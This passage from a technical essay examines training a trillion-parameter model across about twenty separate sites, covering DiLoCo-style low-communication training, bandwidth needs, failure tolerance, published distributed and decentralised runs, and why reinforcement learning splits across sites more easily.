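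At the start of each round, all the sites have the same parameters. Each trains on its own data for a fixed number of steps, H, so the copies gradually drift apart. The software then compares each copy with the starting point:

average change = sum over all sites of (old parameters − new parameters) / number of sites

A second optimiser, the procedure that turns proposed changes into an update, applies this average to the shared model. It keeps some momentum from earlier rounds, which produces a better model than simply averaging the copies. The sites then start the next round from the updated parameters.

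Synchronising every H steps instead of every step divides the total traffic by H, but the traffic still comes in a burst at the end of each round. At the average rate of 6.4 gigabits a second, an exchange after 500 steps would take 5,000 seconds, as long as the steps took. If the accelerators waited for each exchange, the run would take twice as long.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) deals with this by dividing the model into fragments and synchronising them at different times while training continues. It also sends each value as 4 bits instead of 16 or 32. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), these methods together cut the bandwidth needed about 100-fold compared with basic data-parallel training.

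The trillion-parameter model on 20 sites would then need the following speeds, if the traffic is spread evenly:

| Steps between synchronisations | At 2 bytes per parameter | At 4 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 133 Gb/s | 33 Gb/s |
| 100 | 32 Gb/s | 8 Gb/s |
| 500 | 6.4 Gb/s | 1.6 Gb/s |

Leased commercial lines can reach these speeds, but reducing communication between sites can make the model worse. Epoch AI uses results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) to estimate that going from one worker to eight is like losing a third of the training computation. If the penalty kept growing at the same rate, 20 sites with a combined 1,000 MW would do only as well as about 560 MW in one place. This extrapolation may be too pessimistic for large models, because newer tests found little or no loss with eight workers.

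### When one site fails

In ordinary data-parallel training, every site has to finish its part before any can continue. If a site loses power or its fibre breaks, the others wait until the software removes it from the run. The remaining 19 can then continue with 95% of the computing power.

Google's newest version of DiLoCo avoids the wait. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which each independent group of accelerators, called a learner, sends its parameters to a central program. The program combines whatever arrives within a short time, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data and none to those that are missing. When a missing learner returns, it copies the current model and optimiser state from another learner while the rest keep training. For a trillion-parameter model, copying about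 6 terabytes at 32 gigabits a second would take about 25 minutes.

In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, training them as one group spent 58% of the time on useful work, even though the group could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Splitting the chips into eight groups, called learners, raised this to 88%. As a rule of thumb, a run with M learners loses about as much time as a single group with 1/M as many chips. Assuming three-minute stops, as before, splitting the 1,000 MW cluster into 20 independent sites would cut its lost time from about 30% to 2%.

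The simulated failure rate is high compared with Meta's record for Llama 3, which works out at about one interruption per accelerator every six years. At Meta's rate, the benefit would be smaller than the simulation suggests. An operator could also get much of that benefit in a single mountain by dividing the accelerators into independent groups.

Independent learners would be especially useful if the caverns opened at different times. In one test, Douillard, Rush and colleagues started with four learners and at times raised the number to 16. This cut the training time by 38% for the same total computation and had no clear effect on the model's scores. In another, they combined two generations of Google's chips, with the slowest learners 18% behind the fastest before they added further variation. The model performed about as well as one trained with learners that all waited for each other.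 An operator could therefore start a run in the first few caverns and add the others as they opened, even if the later ones had newer chips.

### What the tests have shown

In the best test over real distances, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four US regions. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a network speed of 2 to 5 gigabits a second and training more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. That comparison is rather unfair to the conventional method because Google reserved no extra bandwidth for it, and Douillard, Rush and colleagues call the comparison "somewhat contrived". Their more useful result is that the distant learners trained about as fast as learners in a single data centre.

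The evidence on quality comes from separate experiments with models of up to 9 billion parameters. At 9 billion, the model trained by eight learners averaged 68.0% on text tests and 55.3% on image tests, compared with 67.8% and 56.2% for ordinary training. The learners synchronised each part of the model every 24 steps, far more often than in the original DiLoCo experiment. With 16 learners, a 2-billion-parameter model did about as well on text as with eight, but its average on image tests fell from 37.6% to 33.6%. Douillard, Rush and colleagues expect larger models and longer training to reduce this gap. Twenty sites would slightly exceed the number of learners they tested.

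In one test, compressing updates from 16 bits per value to 4 raised the model's prediction error by only 0.09%, but compressing them to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

Two other projects trained models over ordinary internet connections in 2026. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, trained by participants who could join and leave during the run. The model was "broadly competitive" with models of similar size trained on conventional clusters. Avraham and colleagues used 330 computers, mostly with consumer graphics cards, to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days. Connections ran at hundreds of megabits a second, and computers joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster.

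Avraham and colleagues had to split the model's layers between computers because a single graphics card couldn't hold the whole model. A 50 MW site has thousands of accelerators and wouldn't need to, so their 63% is probably a poor guide to what a run across caverns would achieve. Their run is better evidence that training can continue when computers frequently drop out.

*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a less favourable result from three supercomputers with different hardware, which trained a small model together and synchronised every 1,000 steps. Communication added only 6% to the training time, and no data was lost when sites left. But the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for training in one place. The experiment was small and ran through the data only once, but it shows that training across sites can produce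 a noticeably worse model even when communication adds little time.

| Run | Parameters | Sites or participants | Connection | Compared with training in one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, distance test | 12 billion | 8 learners in 4 US regions | 2–5 Gb/s | About the same speed |
| Google, quality test | 9 billion | 8 learners | Synchronised every 24 steps | Text 68.0% against 67.8%, images 55.3% against 56.2% |
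| *Covenant-72B* | 72 billion | Open to volunteers | Ordinary internet | Broadly competitive |
| Avraham and colleagues | 8.6 billion | 330 computers | Hundreds of Mb/s | Slightly worse, at 63% of the efficiency |
| Three supercomputers | Small | 3 | Synchronised every 1,000 steps | Perplexity 34.7 against 28.2 |

All these runs are far smaller than a frontier run. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet training runs had used 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the computation used for the largest models. One 50 MW site could do 6 × 10^23 FLOP in about eight hours. The tests show that the methods work with many participants and slow connections, but nobody has published a low-communication run that used even one such site for a few months.

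### What Google and Microsoft have said

Large companies have trained models across several buildings or campuses but have published few details. Epoch AI says Google used data-parallel training for Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and roughly estimates that there were two to four buildings with a combined power of 20 to 200 MW. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* reports that Google DeepMind has trained models across multiple campuses. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* reports that the first Gemini model used more than one data centre, though the number of sites and the distances between them are unknown.

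In the longest-distance test Epoch reports for a very large model, NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. The test supports the calculation for fast, dedicated connections better than the internet runs do, but it involved only two sites.

Microsoft has said it wants its network to support "large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions". Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, as saying that the company had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion. The statement and the deals are strong evidence that Microsoft takes the idea seriously, but fibre also carries ordinary cloud traffic, and neither shows that Microsoft has trained a frontier model this way.

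Epoch expects companies to keep choosing large single campuses as long as they can get enough power for them, because they are simpler to run. An operator limited by rock, rivers or the risk of attack might instead spread the run across several sites.

### Why reinforcement learning divides more easily

In reinforcement learning, most of the accelerator time goes to generating answers, which the training software then scores. A site that generates answers needs a recent copy of the model and a set of tasks, but it doesn't have to exchange gradients with other sites. It sends back its answers, and a billion tokens of text take only a few gigabytes.

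A generating site's copy of the model can be slightly out of date. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, sites often generate answers with a version that is two to five updates old, so they can keep working while the next version arrives. Suppose the training site produced a new version of the trillion-parameter model every ten minutes and the generating sites could be two versions behind. Each would have 20 minutes to receive 2 terabytes, which requires about 13 gigabits a second. If a generating site failed, the run would lose only the answers in progress there.

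Scher and Thiergart rely on the same difference in traffic when they propose restricting the outside connections of AI chips. A connection can be fast enough to carry a model's answers but too slow to carry gradients.

According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 was the largest decentralised run of this kind up to the end of 2025. It used more than 800 nodes to generate answers and improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The software discarded groups of answers that all earned the same score, because the model could not learn from them. This increased the share of work that the operator could divide, and generating answers used four times as much computing power as updating the model.

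At that ratio, 16 of the 20 caverns could generate answers while four updated the model. Those four would still have to exchange gradients, so the operator might prefer to combine them into one 200 MW site. The evidence again comes from a much smaller scale, and Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2, in a centralised cluster. Someone also has to pretrain the model first, but an operator who started from a strong open-weight model, as INTELLECT-2 did, could avoid that stage and use the scattered caverns mainly to generate answers, the work that is easiest to divide.
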